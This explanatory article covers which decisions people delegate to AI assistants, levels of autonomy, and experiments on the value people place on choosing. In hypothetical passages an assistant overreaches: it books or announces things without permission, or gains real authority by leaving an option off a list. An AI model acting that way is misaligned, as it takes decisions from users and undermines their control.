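# Which decisions people want to delegate to AI, and how an assistant can tell

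## What does it mean to hand a decision to an AI assistant?

Delegating a decision means letting another person or a machine make it, rather than taking advice and deciding yourself. People have long delegated to travel agents, fund managers, and friends who know good restaurants. Software became a serious option once language models, the programs behind chatbots, could search the web, fill in forms, send messages and spend money. Developers call such a program an AI agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and acts within an environment. An AI assistant, in the everyday sense, is an agent that works on one person's behalf.

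Researchers in psychology, economics and computer science all study what people are willing to hand over, but some mean handing over the work and others mean handing over the choice.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz et al., 2026) begins with a fictional user called Maya. Her agent has drafted a reply to her landlord, rebooked a cheaper flight for her sister's wedding, flagged a forgotten subscription and suggested a dinner recipe. She approves all of it with a tap. She hesitates when the agent then offers to write up her therapy journal, adjust her blood-pressure medication schedule and negotiate her pay.

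Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to arrange her trip to her sister's wedding in another city. The assistant could choose the flight, the hotel, the gift and the wording of a message to the family. In principle, it could also decide whether she goes at all. She would probably be more willing to delegate some of these decisions than others, and another traveller would have different preferences.

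### Advice, execution and the decision itself

If the assistant recommends a hotel near the venue and the traveller books it, she has taken advice. The decision was hers, even if she follows every recommendation she gets. If she has already picked the hotel and the assistant enters the dates and her card number, it has executed her decision. If she types "find me somewhere to stay" and the assistant chooses and books a hotel, she has delegated the decision.

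Most older research on trust in automation dealt with advice. Wheeler and colleagues point out that handing over an entire task is different, since the system may also plan and carry out actions for the user. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) treats any use of an agent that can act on outside systems as delegation. This definition has some merit, because even specific instructions often leave the assistant something to decide. A request to book one particular hotel leaves open small choices such as the type of bed, the breakfast and the booking site, and the assistant will settle them if nobody else does. But the definition doesn't distinguish a traveller who names the hotel, and so keeps the choice she cares about, from one who types "somewhere to stay".

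It helps to count decisions instead of tasks. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, did this for about 400,000 programming sessions in *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). An AI classifier listed every meaningful decision in a session, attributed each to the user or to Claude, and labeled it as planning or execution. Planning decisions concern what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions concern how to do it: which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. Users made most of the planning decisions, and Claude made most of the execution decisions.

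The same division fits the trip. Whether to go, how long to stay and how much to spend are planning decisions, while the choice of booking site and the order of the searches are execution decisions. But where the boundary falls depends on the person. The hotel is a detail of execution for a traveller who wants only a bed, but if her relatives are all staying in the same guesthouse, it determines how much of the weekend she spends with them. Once she has decided to send her family a message, writing it looks like execution, yet the wording may matter more to her than the flight. Feng and colleagues list a version of this difficulty as an open question. They ask where long-term planning, which belongs to the user, ends and the short-term planning an agent may do by itself begins.

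Each decision has a decision right, the authority to make it, which is separate from the ability to make it well. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), a survey of AI systems that produce documents, images and software, treats correctness and authority as separate questions: evidence can support an action without giving the system permission to take it, and a model's confidence does not replace that permission. An assistant may know from years of email that the traveller will attend her sister's wedding, but it has no right to accept the invitation unless she has given it that right.

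### Levels of control

People can delegate part of a decision, and engineers began grading the degrees of delegation long before language models existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. An operator at the surface could steer an arm by hand or leave a short routine, such as unscrewing a nut, to the computer. They described ten ways of dividing a job between the operator and the computer. In the wording that later became standard, the computer offers no help at level 1, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The scale looks like this when grouped into five levels of control and applied to the hotel.

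| Level of control | What happens with the hotel | Levels on the 1978 scale |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant leaves the matter to the person | The traveller searches and books for herself | 1 |
| It offers options | It lists all the hotels near the venue (2), or a shortlist of a few (3) | 2–3 |
| It proposes and waits | It recommends one hotel (4), or recommends one and books it if she agrees (5) | 4–5 |
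| It acts and reports | It books unless she objects within the hour (6), or books and then tells her (7) | 6–7 |
| It acts alone | It books and tells her only if she asks (8), only if it judges that she should know (9), or not at all (10) | 8–10 |

The largest step is from level 5 to level 6. At level 5 the assistant waits for the traveller to answer before it books a hotel, while at level 6 it treats her silence as consent and books the hotel even if her phone is off.

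Sheridan later helped to revise these levels. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. Each function can have its own level of automation. In the flight example, the assistant might collect every fare, rank the results by price and arrival time, and buy the ticket the traveller picks. Automation is then high for every function except selection. If the assistant instead picks the flight and the traveller types in her own card details, the machine still does three of the four jobs, but it now makes the choice. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which deals with supply chains, similarly notes that an organisation can delegate authority at several stages of a decision, not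 just when carrying it out.

Early research on delegation to AI used a shorter scale. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) offered survey respondents four degrees of delegation: the person works alone, the person leads and the AI assists, the AI leads and the person assists, or the AI does everything once it has the task. Respondents chose one degree for each whole task, and tasks ranged from cleaning the house to breaking up with a romantic partner. This works for a task that involves only one decision, but it would give the traveller a single answer for the flight, the gift and the message.

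Feng and colleagues built their scale for present-day agents and named its five levels after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They illustrate it with a request from a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. They work through this request at all five levels, keeping the model, tools and computer the same.

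- An operator plans the research and does much of it. The agent suggests search queries and summarises reports on demand.
- A collaborator edits a plan that the agent has drafted, and the two share out the tasks. The user can take over any part of the work at any time.
- A consultant comments on the plan and answers questions as the work proceeds, but cannot take the controls directly.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a signature for a consequential action.
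- An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference between a consultant and an approver with the format of a final report. An agent may ask a user who is a consultant what they want from the report. If the user is an approver, the agent has already chosen an informal document in bullet points and asks only for confirmation. With the wedding gift, the assistant would ask a consultant what the sister likes, but would ask an approver whether to order the casserole dish it has chosen.

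Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately, whatever its capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, however, includes a scale that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, on which higher levels of autonomy arrive as AI grows more capable. (The "consultant" on that scale is the AI, whereas Feng and colleagues use the word for the user.) The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Capability limits how much an agent can do unaided, but an assistant that could book the entire trip by itself can still stop before every payment.

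Organisations face the same choice on a larger scale. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines five levels of allowed autonomy, from "hands on" to "mind off", based on how much accountability an organisation will accept for an agent's actions. Over the top three levels, people move from supervising the work, to setting rules beforehand, to delegating authority within those rules. An individual does something similar with a standing rule, an instruction given in advance that covers a class of actions, such as "book any hotel under $200 a night, but always ask before making a non-refundable payment".

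### Why a single scale misleads

A person may want to keep the final say even when the AI does all the work. One respondent in Wheeler and colleagues' survey wanted an AI to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". This person could reasonably answer "all of it" if asked how much of the task the AI should do, but would answer "me" if asked who should decide.

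Wheeler and colleagues asked their own respondents the "how much" question, with five answers from "none" to "the entire amount", and call the result automation preference. They concluded, partly from written answers like the one above, that this measure is too coarse. They propose four separate dimensions: execution (how much of the task the AI performs), collaboration (how far the person stays involved), leadership (how far the AI directs the activity) and authority (whether consequential actions remain subject to the person's approval or override). Even one small job can involve different levels of each. For example, the assistant might suggest whom to write to and when, the traveller might supply a story from childhood, and the assistant might then write every sentence of the message to the family, with nothing sent until she has read it.

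Sheridan and Verplank's level 5 accurately describes someone who wants the work done for them but wants to keep the final say, though only for one decision. Problems arise when a single number has to cover the many decisions in a whole trip, or when people answer a survey question about the amount of work and readers interpret their answers as being about authority.

Scales of control also leave out what the action does. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore adds a second scale to that of Feng and colleagues, for the agent's reach. Two assistants at the same level of control pose very different risks if one can only search for fares and the other can use a credit card. The paper also treats reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. The traveller can cancel a refundable room that was booked without her approval, but she can't take back a tactless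 message to her mother even if she approved every word.

A person can have the final say without controlling the decision. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished in 1997 between formal authority, the right to decide on paper, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI systems, which can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs while managers keep the formal sign-off. If the assistant shows the traveller three hotels and leaves out the guesthouse where her cousins are staying, she chooses freely, but the best option isn't on the list. Timing also matters. Maya made the decision herself if the ticket change was waiting for her tap. If the airline had already changed the ticket, she was only acknowledging her agent's decision, though the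 screen could look the same in both cases.

The control an agent needs from people is also easy to confuse with the control people want. Feng and colleagues suggest measuring autonomy by giving an agent a task without help, then adding human involvement round by round until it succeeds. This finds the least involvement the agent needs. It doesn't measure how much involvement people want. A good agent could presumably make most hotel bookings without help, but the traveller may still want to choose the hotel.

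### Overreach and over-asking

An assistant can misjudge who should decide in two ways. It overreaches when it settles a decision that the person wanted to make or had not authorised it to make. It over-asks when it returns a decision that the person wanted to delegate. If a traveller had been looking forward to choosing a gift, buying it for her unprompted would be overreach. If she had said that any flight before noon would do, asking her to pick between two equivalent morning flights would be over-asking.

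"Over-delegation" is a poor name for either error, because in ordinary speech it can mean that a person leaves too much to the assistant or that the assistant hands too much back to the person.

An assistant can meet one half of the definition of overreach without meeting the other. A traveller who says "sort out the hotel, I don't mind" has authorised the booking. If the assistant puts her across town from her family and she finds that she did want a say, it has overreached on the first half, deciding something she wanted a say in, but not on the second, acting without permission. If it pays for a seat with more legroom without permission and she turns out not to care, it has overreached only on the second half. Which half matters more depends on the stakes. When an assistant spends money or speaks in someone's name, the lack of permission is serious even if the person would have agreed.

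An assistant can ask for a fact it lacks without over-asking. After asking "Is your partner coming?", it can still choose the room itself. Asking "Which of these rooms would you like?" also interrupts the user, but it gives the choice back to her, and she may have wanted to be rid of it.

The same assistant can ask too many questions and also act without permission. It might ask six questions about luggage and then, without checking, tell the whole family that the traveller will give a speech. Making it more cautious about everything would prevent the announcement but lead to even more questions about luggage, and making it bolder would do the reverse. For much the same reason, *Agentic Artifact Creation* recommends attaching permission to particular decisions and actions, so that controls stop unauthorised choices without constantly interrupting routine work.

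Neither error depends on how good the outcome is. If an assistant books the hotel the traveller would have picked, at a better price than she would have found, it has still overreached if she wanted to choose the hotel herself.

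## Why do people give up money to make their own choices?

A traveller may want to choose her own hotel because she expects to choose better than her assistant. She knows which kinds of street keep her awake and how far she can walk in formal shoes. The decision right then has what economists call instrumental value, because it gets her a better room. She may also want to choose for the sake of choosing, and would then keep the decision even if the assistant's hotel were a little better. Her control premium is the expected gain she gives up to decide for herself.

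In ordinary life it is very hard to tell whether someone gives up money because she values control or for another reason. A traveler who turns down a cheaper room that an assistant found might be paying for control, or she might distrust the photographs. Experimenters therefore use decisions where they know what each result is worth to the person, and check whether she still gives up money to choose for herself.

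### Putting a price on a decision right

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) had pairs of participants in Zurich, mostly students, play a delegation game. One player, the principal, starts with the right to run a project and can pass that right to the other player, the agent. Whoever runs the project picks one of two versions, and in most rounds the principal earns more from one and the agent from the other. The player in charge also picks an effort level between 0 and 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. Only that player pays for the effort, and the cost rises steeply as effort increases.

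The principal names the lowest effort at which she would let the agent take over the project. The agent has already chosen his effort in private, and he gets the project if that effort reaches her minimum. Her best strategy is to name the effort at which she would be equally happy delegating or keeping control. She doesn't have to guess what the agent will do, just as a seller who sets a reserve price doesn't have to guess the bids. If she were asked only whether to delegate, her answer would depend on how hard she expected him to work.

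She also states how much effort she will make if she keeps the project. Her answers define two lotteries. In the control lottery, she runs the project with the effort she stated. In the delegation lottery, the agent makes the minimum effort she demanded and picks the version he prefers. Her minimum implies that she finds the two lotteries equally attractive once the value of the decision right is counted.

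In the second part of the experiment, the principals put prices on gambles. Each principal sees the 20 lotteries that her choices produced over ten rounds, in random order and with no mention of projects or agents. For each one she states a certainty equivalent, the smallest sure payment she would accept instead of the gamble. Nobody holds a decision right over anybody here, so her prices leave it out. If she now prices the delegation lottery above the control lottery, the decision right must have made up the difference during the game:

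*control premium = certainty equivalent of the delegation lottery − certainty equivalent of the control lottery*

In one round, success pays the principal 220 points in her preferred version and 190 in the agent's, and failure pays 100 in both. Suppose she would make an effort of 60, which costs her 36 points. Her control lottery is then a 60% chance of 184 points and a 40% chance of 64, for an average of 136. If the agent took over and made an effort of 40, she would pay nothing for effort and have a 40% chance of 190 and a 60% chance of 100, which also averages 136. A principal who cared only about her average winnings would therefore set her minimum at 40.

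Now suppose she demands 60. Her delegation lottery becomes a 60% chance of 190 and a 40% chance of 100, which averages 154. If she later values each lottery at its average, her control premium is 154 − 136 = 18 points. During the game, she would have turned down agents who would have earned her, on average, up to 18 points more than she could expect to earn herself.

Of the 69 real principals, 83% behaved this way, pricing their delegation lotteries higher than their control lotteries. The premium averaged 16.7%, but it shrinks to 7.1% when Bartling and colleagues compare the lotteries' average payouts instead of the principals' own prices. Doubling all the payoffs roughly doubled the premium in absolute terms, so people were not paying a small fixed amount to feel in charge.

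The premium was also larger when the two players wanted the same, or nearly the same, version of the project. This would be surprising if people kept control to protect themselves from others. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people enjoy a decision more when it also benefits the other person. The practical reasons for keeping control are stronger when interests conflict, but the measure is designed to exclude them.

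### Overconfidence and the cost of betting on yourself

People might also hold on to decisions because they overrate themselves. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) tested this in *The Control Premium* by recording participants' beliefs separately from their bets. An earlier version, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), gives the full procedure. Each participant previewed logic questions for 15 seconds each and estimated the chance that she would answer her own questions correctly, and that her partner would answer his. She then made a series of choices between two bets, one paying $20 if she got one of her questions right and the other paying $20 if her partner got one of his right. While choosing, she saw only the two probabilities she had given earlier.

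In the published results, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions if they had followed their own estimates and wanted only money, but they actually did so in 64.9%. The average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15% of the expected earnings from these bets. Overconfidence can explain why the 56.4% benchmark is above 50%, but it can't explain the gap between 56.4% and 64.9%, because the benchmark already includes participants' overconfidence.

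Participants paid attention to the cost. In the 2012 version, they almost always took the better bet when their two estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points, and most of the exceptions came when the estimates were close. By a strict count, Owens and colleagues found that 18 of the 69 people who behaved consistently paid to bet on themselves, six paid to bet on their partner and 45 did neither. Telling participants more about the partner's ability did not lower the average individual premium, which makes it less likely that they were just avoiding uncertainty about the partner.

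A bet on one's own quiz answer is not quite a decision right, because the partner never chooses for the participant. *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) came closer to ordinary delegation and also tested whether people would pay to make choices that could only lose them money. Its 50 participants first spent 120 trials choosing between pairs of coloured shapes. In one block the right shape won £10, and in the other the wrong shape lost £10. The outcomes followed no rule, and everyone was right half the time.

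On later trials, participants could choose a shape themselves or delegate to an advisor they knew was a computer algorithm. The screen showed the advisor's success rate and fee. Half the advisors offered a better average result than guessing and half offered a worse one, so someone interested only in money would have delegated half the time. Participants delegated on about 29% of trials, whether they faced gains or losses. When the advisor offered the better average result, they still chose for themselves on 47% of gain trials and 48% of loss trials. When the advisor offered a worse one, they delegated only about 5% of the time.

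In the gain block, guessing earned £5 a trial on average, but the typical participant preferred guessing until the advisor was worth £8.15, a control premium of £3.15. In the loss block, the premium was £4.18. Participants believed they guessed right 57% of the time, and allowing for this belief reduced the premiums to £2.50 and £3.53. These are large amounts for a £10 bet, though they varied widely from person to person. Participants actually gave up only about £0.70 a trial, partly because keeping the choice was the better option on half the trials.

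Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that people knew they were giving up money to choose for themselves. At the end, participants estimated how well they had delegated, and on average their estimates matched their record. People who had delegated badly also tended to rate themselves lower, although the correlations were modest (0.38 for losses and 0.27 for gains, the latter just short of statistical significance). This is decent evidence that participants had a rough idea of their overall performance, but weaker evidence that they recognized when a particular advisor was the better bet and knowingly paid to overrule it. They rated their own accuracy with the shapes only once, at the end, so someone who had felt sure about one pair may have kept that choice because they expected to win.

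People do not always keep control over unpleasant outcomes. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* (2022) describes a 1980 experiment in which participants could prevent a painful electric shock by reacting quickly. Those who felt quick enough kept control, and the others gave it to a faster partner. People may find it easier to recognise that their reactions are slow than that their guesses about shapes are bad.

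### Paying to choose between equally good options

The delegation game is complicated, and any mistake in finding the point of indifference distorts the measured premium. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) use a simpler test in *Choosing (not) to choose*. They first find two options that a person values equally, then ask what she would pay to choose between them herself. Since neither option is better for her, choosing brings no practical benefit.

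The options are again lotteries. One stays fixed and pays 600 points with a 25% chance or 1,600 with a 75% chance. The other pays 600 points or a larger prize with equal chances, and over ten choices a computer adjusts the larger prize until the participant has no preference between the two lotteries. She then faces a series of prices, some negative, for choosing between the lotteries herself instead of letting another participant choose.

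Across 1,422 people recruited online, the average premium was 5% of the expected value of the lottery. But the median was only 12 points on a lottery worth 1,350, or less than 1%. The average conceals quite different kinds of people:

- 53.8% would pay to choose, and they offered 14% of the expected value on average.
- 19.1% would pay nothing either way.
- 27.1% would pay to have the other participant choose, and they offered 9% on average.

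Freundt and colleagues checked that participants valued the two options equally. Of the 743 people who chose for themselves, 49.3% took the fixed lottery and 50.7% took the adjusted one, as expected if they were indifferent. A laboratory version with higher stakes and Swiss students gave a similar distribution of premiums, with a positive average and a median of zero. The average premium is smaller than in the Zurich game and the quiz, which they attribute to having removed more of the practical reasons for keeping control. This is probably the best available estimate of how much people value choosing for its own sake, and it suggests that the typical person has a real but slight wish to do so.

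People who pay to choose may instead just dislike leaving things to chance, since a stranger's pick between two lotteries they value equally is much like a coin toss. Freundt and colleagues ran a further experiment in which participants could delegate to an actual coin, and the average premium fell from 67 points to 33. Dislike of chance should have affected both versions, so the drop suggests that some people specifically object to another person choosing for them. The remaining 33 points could reflect a wish to choose, a dislike of chance or both.

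### Power, independence or self-reliance

A principal who keeps her project decides what happens to the agent, avoids depending on him and carries out her own plan. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated these three motives by repeating the Zurich game with different agents. They analysed the choices of 274 principals, all students in France or Japan.

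Some principals faced a human agent, as in the original, and others faced a computer program with no person behind it. For a third group, a program made the agent's decisions, but a human who had no say received the agent's winnings. Against the program alone, a principal has nobody to dominate or be independent of, so any premium must come from what Ferreira and colleagues call self-reliance, the desire to carry out one's own decision. When a passive human receives the winnings, the principal can also exercise power over someone. When that human makes the decisions too, the premium can also reflect a wish for independence, meaning that the principal dislikes being affected by another person's decision. Subtracting one premium from another gives the weight of each motive.

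| Motive | How it is calculated | France (points) | Japan (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reliance | Premium against the program alone | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| Power | Premium with a passive human, minus premium against the program alone | 5.9 | −9.5 |
| Independence | Premium against a human agent, minus premium with a passive human | −1.1 | −12.1 |

Only the self-reliance figures differ from zero at the usual 5% level. The experiment also replicated the main Zurich result. Principals in every group priced the delegation lotteries 13 to 25% above the control lotteries.

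If this is right, people still want to decide for themselves when the delegate is a machine instead of a person. A traveller who would rather not let her cousin pick the hotel may feel the same about software. However, the program in the game was a poor stand-in for a capable assistant, because it set its effort at random and the principals knew it. Ferreira and colleagues did run extra treatments to test for a dislike of randomness, and found that it played no significant part. Self-reliance is also a loose label for whatever motives remain when no other person is involved, which could include pride, enjoyment or a habit of doing things oneself.

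The evidence on independence conflicts. Ferreira and colleagues found no sign that people valued it, but they report that Neri and Rommeswinkel, using a different game, found that people did. The coin experiment also points towards independence, because people paid more to avoid having a person decide for them than to avoid having a coin decide. Power has the weakest support, since neither study found that people valued it.

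### Rejecting help that changes nothing

In all these experiments, people who keep control can affect the result or might imagine that they can. Sloof and von Siemens found in 2017 that people would pay to choose which of two identical lotteries to play, apparently because they believed their choice improved their luck. Psychologists call this the illusion of control. It is unlikely to explain the Zurich premium, because Bartling and colleagues also let their principals pay to roll the dice that determined their winnings, and 91% would pay nothing.

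In *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* (Lübbecke and Schnedler, 2020), participants worked on a logical puzzle, and another participant, the "paternalist", could then step in with the correct solution. Participants who had already solved the puzzle could pay to keep their own answer, though this would not change the result because the two answers were the same. About a fifth of them did so. They were willing to pay €2.10 on average, about 26% of the bonus for solving the puzzle.

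Lübbecke and Schnedler then varied what the paternalist found out. When he learned only whether the solver had rejected his help, about 25% of solvers rejected it. The rate stayed at about 25% when he also learned that her solution was correct, so solvers were not rejecting help to prove their competence. It fell to about 14% when he learned that the solution was correct but not whether she had rejected his help, so some solvers wanted him to know that they had refused. The remaining 14% rejected help even though nobody would know, and did so more often than participants made equally costly mistakes. Lübbecke and Schnedler conclude that these people wanted to be the author of the solution.

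The desire for authorship is a narrower motive than self-reliance. Someone who wants to control the result needs the final say, but someone who wants to be its author may be content if her own contribution remains visible. For example, the assistant could edit the message she wrote to her family instead of replacing it with a new one that says the same things. However, four out of five solvers accepted the redundant help, so this motive seems to be strong in a minority and weak or absent in most people.

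### Where the wish for control might come from

Psychologists had described a need for control well before economists measured how much money people would give up for it. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* (2019) traces this need to a basic drive to influence one's surroundings through one's own actions. On this account, people find having a choice attractive in itself. When their actions bring good results, they like choosing more, and over time they can come to believe that they are generally in control.

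Animal experiments are consistent with this. Typically, the subject first picks between a "free" branch, which leads to a choice of two actions, and a "forced" branch, which allows only one. *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (2023) lists preferences for choice in rats, pigeons and monkeys as well as humans. If pigeons show the preference, it can't come entirely from pride or ideas about personal freedom. It may not come from a desire for control either, since an animal could prefer the free branch out of curiosity, or to explore options that might bring rewards later.

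Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues offer some guesses about why people would like choosing for themselves. Things we pick for ourselves usually suit us better than things others pick for us, so a general liking for choice would serve us well most of the time. They cite a 2010 paper by Leotti, Iyengar and Ochsner to support the claim that environments with choice tend to be more rewarding. Choosing also teaches us which actions lead to rewards, which we don't learn when someone else acts for us. These explanations are plausible, but the shape experiment did not test them.

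Freundt and colleagues found no reliable relationship between what participants paid to choose and their scores on several established scales, including one for how much they desire control and one for how far they feel in charge of their own lives. If the wish to choose were a general trait, these scales might have detected it. A user who says she likes to be in control has therefore revealed little about how much money she would give up to choose for herself, at least for lotteries.

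### What small bets leave out

The sums in these experiments were small. Participants in Zurich earned about 75 Swiss francs for two to three hours, and the average premium that Freundt and colleagues measured online was less than seven pence. The finding that the premium grows with the stakes comes from doubling payoffs of this size. The experiments therefore don't justify applying the Zurich figure of 16.7% to a $3,000 trip and concluding that the traveller would give up about $500 to plan it herself.

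The experiments also remove most of what makes real decisions pleasant or tiresome. A person might pay to make her own choice between two lotteries, which takes seconds, but gladly hand over the job of comparing forty hotels, which can take an evening. Ferreira and colleagues call their own setting abstract and demanding, and suggest moving to more natural ones. Freundt and colleagues point out that if autonomy works like an ordinary good, each further choice may be worth less to someone who already makes plenty of them. A person whose assistant brings her dozens of decisions a day could therefore value the next one much less than a participant who makes only a few in a laboratory.

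The biggest limitation of these experiments is that lotteries, quiz bets and coloured shapes are a narrow sample of the decisions people face. Freundt and colleagues used lotteries because their value can be adjusted in small steps until two options are equally attractive, and they warn that the wish to choose may depend heavily on context. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect people to value choice more when choosing is fun or when they want to be responsible for the result, and less when choosing is a chore. For example, the traveller might give up a fair amount of money to choose her sister's gift but none to choose her seat on the plane.

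## When do people prefer that someone else decides?

In the lottery experiment by Freundt and colleagues, more than a quarter of participants would have paid to have another person choose for them. Beattie and colleagues call this attitude decision aversion in *Psychological Determinants of Decision Attitude* (1994). People are decision-averse if they would rather be given the better of two options than choose between them, and decision-seeking if they would rather choose, even though choosing can't get them anything better.

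Suppose the traveller prefers a room with a balcony to one without. If she is happier when her cousin hands her the balcony key than when he lets her choose between the two keys, she is averse to that decision. She gets the same room either way, so she must be avoiding something about choosing itself, such as the effort, the doubt or the responsibility. In less tidy cases, she might also delegate because her cousin knows the hotel better.

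### Too many options

A long list of options is the best-known reason for not wanting to choose. Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams in a Californian grocery store. Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues (2024), in *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, report that 60% of passers-by stopped at the large display and 40% at the small one. But 30% of those who stopped at the small display bought a jar, compared with 3% at the large one. So about 12 of every 100 passers-by bought jam when the table had 6 kinds, and fewer than 2 when it had 24.

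Iyengar and Lepper also had students choose from 6 or 30 chocolates. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more, but found it harder and more frustrating, and were less satisfied with the chocolate they picked (5.5 on a seven-point scale, against 6.3). Of the students who had seen 6 chocolates, 48% took a box of chocolates as payment instead of money, compared with 12% of those who had seen 30. Psychologists call it choice overload when extra options make people less willing to choose, or less happy with what they chose.

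Other researchers had trouble repeating these results. Scheibehenne tried the jam study in an upscale German supermarket and found no harm from the larger display, and Greifeneder found none with chocolates in a laboratory. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) pooled 63 comparisons from 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The small selections had 7 options on average and the large ones 34. The paper reports each result as a standardised difference, which is the gap between the two groups divided by the spread of individual responses, with positive numbers meaning overload. The difference was 0.77 in the original jam study and 0.88 in the original chocolate study, but the average across all 63 comparisons was 0.02.

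This average combines some large effects in opposite directions. In one of the experiments, published by Chernev in 2003, people chose from 4 or 16 chocolates. The larger selection suited people who already had an ideal chocolate in mind (−0.36) but overloaded those who did not (0.72). Scheibehenne and colleagues estimated that 68% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies, although a few extreme results accounted for much of it. They also found that published papers reported more overload than unpublished ones, and later studies less than earlier ones.

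Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, pooled 99 observations from 7,202 people and looked for the conditions under which overload appears. They identified four, which apply to the traveller's hotels as follows:

- **The set of options is complex.** No hotel is clearly the best, or each has some feature that the others lack, so she can't compare them directly.
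- **The task is difficult.** She has to weigh many attributes, decide quickly or justify her choice to someone.
- **She is unsure what she wants.** She has never been to the city and has no favourite kind of hotel.
- **She wants to spend little effort.** She needs to book something tonight and is not browsing for pleasure.

Once Chernev and colleagues took these conditions into account, the number of options had a significant overall effect.

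The two analyses conflict less than their headline results suggest. The average of 0.02 covers the mix of situations researchers happened to study, while the four conditions describe when longer lists do harm. If longer lists help people who know what they want and hurt some of those who don't, the average can easily be near zero.

Uncertain preferences may be necessary for overload, but they are not enough to produce it reliably. In their 2011 *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010)*, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd pointed out that participants had no strong preferences or expertise in 58 of the 63 comparisons. When they removed everyone with prior preferences, and everyone choosing under time pressure, the average effect rose only to 0.04. They also warned, reasonably, that the idea becomes untestable if researchers add a new condition every time overload fails to appear.

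A third analysis, *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload* (McShane and Böckenholt, 2017), accounted for the tendency of results from the same paper to resemble each other. It found that overload varied substantially with the four conditions and with what researchers measured. The second finding casts doubt on Chernev and colleagues' conclusion that satisfaction, regret, putting off the choice and switching afterwards were interchangeable measures. A long list probably does little harm by itself, but it becomes a burden when the options are hard to compare and the chooser has no favourite and mainly wants to be finished.

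A traveller overloaded by a long list of hotels may still not want anybody else to choose for her. Most overload experiments measure whether people buy something and how satisfied they are, and a better list might improve both. Misuraca and colleagues describe an experiment in which sorting a large selection into categories reduced overload, even when the categories had meaningless labels such as "A" and "B". In another, 24 mobile phones caused overload when they had no brand names but not when they did. The traveller might therefore be content to choose from a shortlist of three hotels herself.

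### Choices people might regret

In *Delegating Decisions*, Steffel and Williams (2018) tested delegation directly. They gave people either an easy or a difficult version of the same kind of decision, and in each case someone offered to decide for them. The first two decisions in the table were real and the last two were imaginary.

| Decision | Easy version | Difficult version | Delegated when easy | Delegated when difficult |
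|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earphones to keep | Silver earbuds or black headphones | Silver earbuds or grey earbuds | 11% | 28% |
| Jelly bean to taste | 5 flavours | 25 flavours | 17% | 28% |
| Whether to have surgery on an injured neck | Plain language | Medical jargon | 20% | 38% |
| New doctor | One doctor better on both main attributes | Each doctor better on one | 29% | 44% |

More people delegated the difficult version of each decision than the easier one, although the jelly bean result fell just short of statistical significance. Most people still chose for themselves in all eight conditions.

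A simple alternative explanation for the earphone result is that people who don't care whether their earbuds are silver or grey lose nothing by letting the experimenter pick. The surgery result is harder to explain this way, because both versions of the experiment offered the same treatments and differed only in wording.

People might also delegate difficult decisions because they don't think them worth the effort. To test this in the experiment with doctors, Steffel and Williams told some participants that they could switch doctors freely, and others that their choice would bind them for a year and that leaving early would be difficult and costly. When the choice was binding, 41% delegated the difficult version and 29% the easy one. When it was not, the figures were 48% and 28%. Importance had no reliable effect. But the binding contract raised participants' ratings of the decision's importance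 only from 4.56 to 4.93 on a seven-point scale, so the experiment compared two moderately important decisions. It doesn't show whether people delegate major decisions, such as choosing a career, differently from trivial ones, such as choosing lunch.

Steffel and Williams attribute the pattern to regret, which they distinguish from disappointment. The traveller is disappointed by a noisy hotel whoever picked it, but she regrets it only if she feels responsible for the choice. Letting her cousin choose makes a noisy hotel less her fault, though it does not make a quiet night more likely.

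In an experiment testing whether delegation reduces responsibility, 196 people imagined a choice between two ice creams they liked about equally, and then disliking the one they got. People who imagined choosing for themselves rated their own responsibility at 5.91 out of 7 and the server's at 1.69. When people imagined asking the server to choose for them, the ratings were 4.52 for themselves and 3.27 for the server. So they expected to shed some of the responsibility, but still held themselves more responsible than the server.

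In a further experiment, Steffel and Williams found that anticipated regret directly predicted whether people would delegate a difficult choice, while anticipated disappointment did not. People were more willing to delegate to experts than to non-experts, but difficulty increased delegation to both. This suggests that people don't delegate only to get a better decision, since they would then have little reason to hand a hard choice to someone who knows no more than they do.

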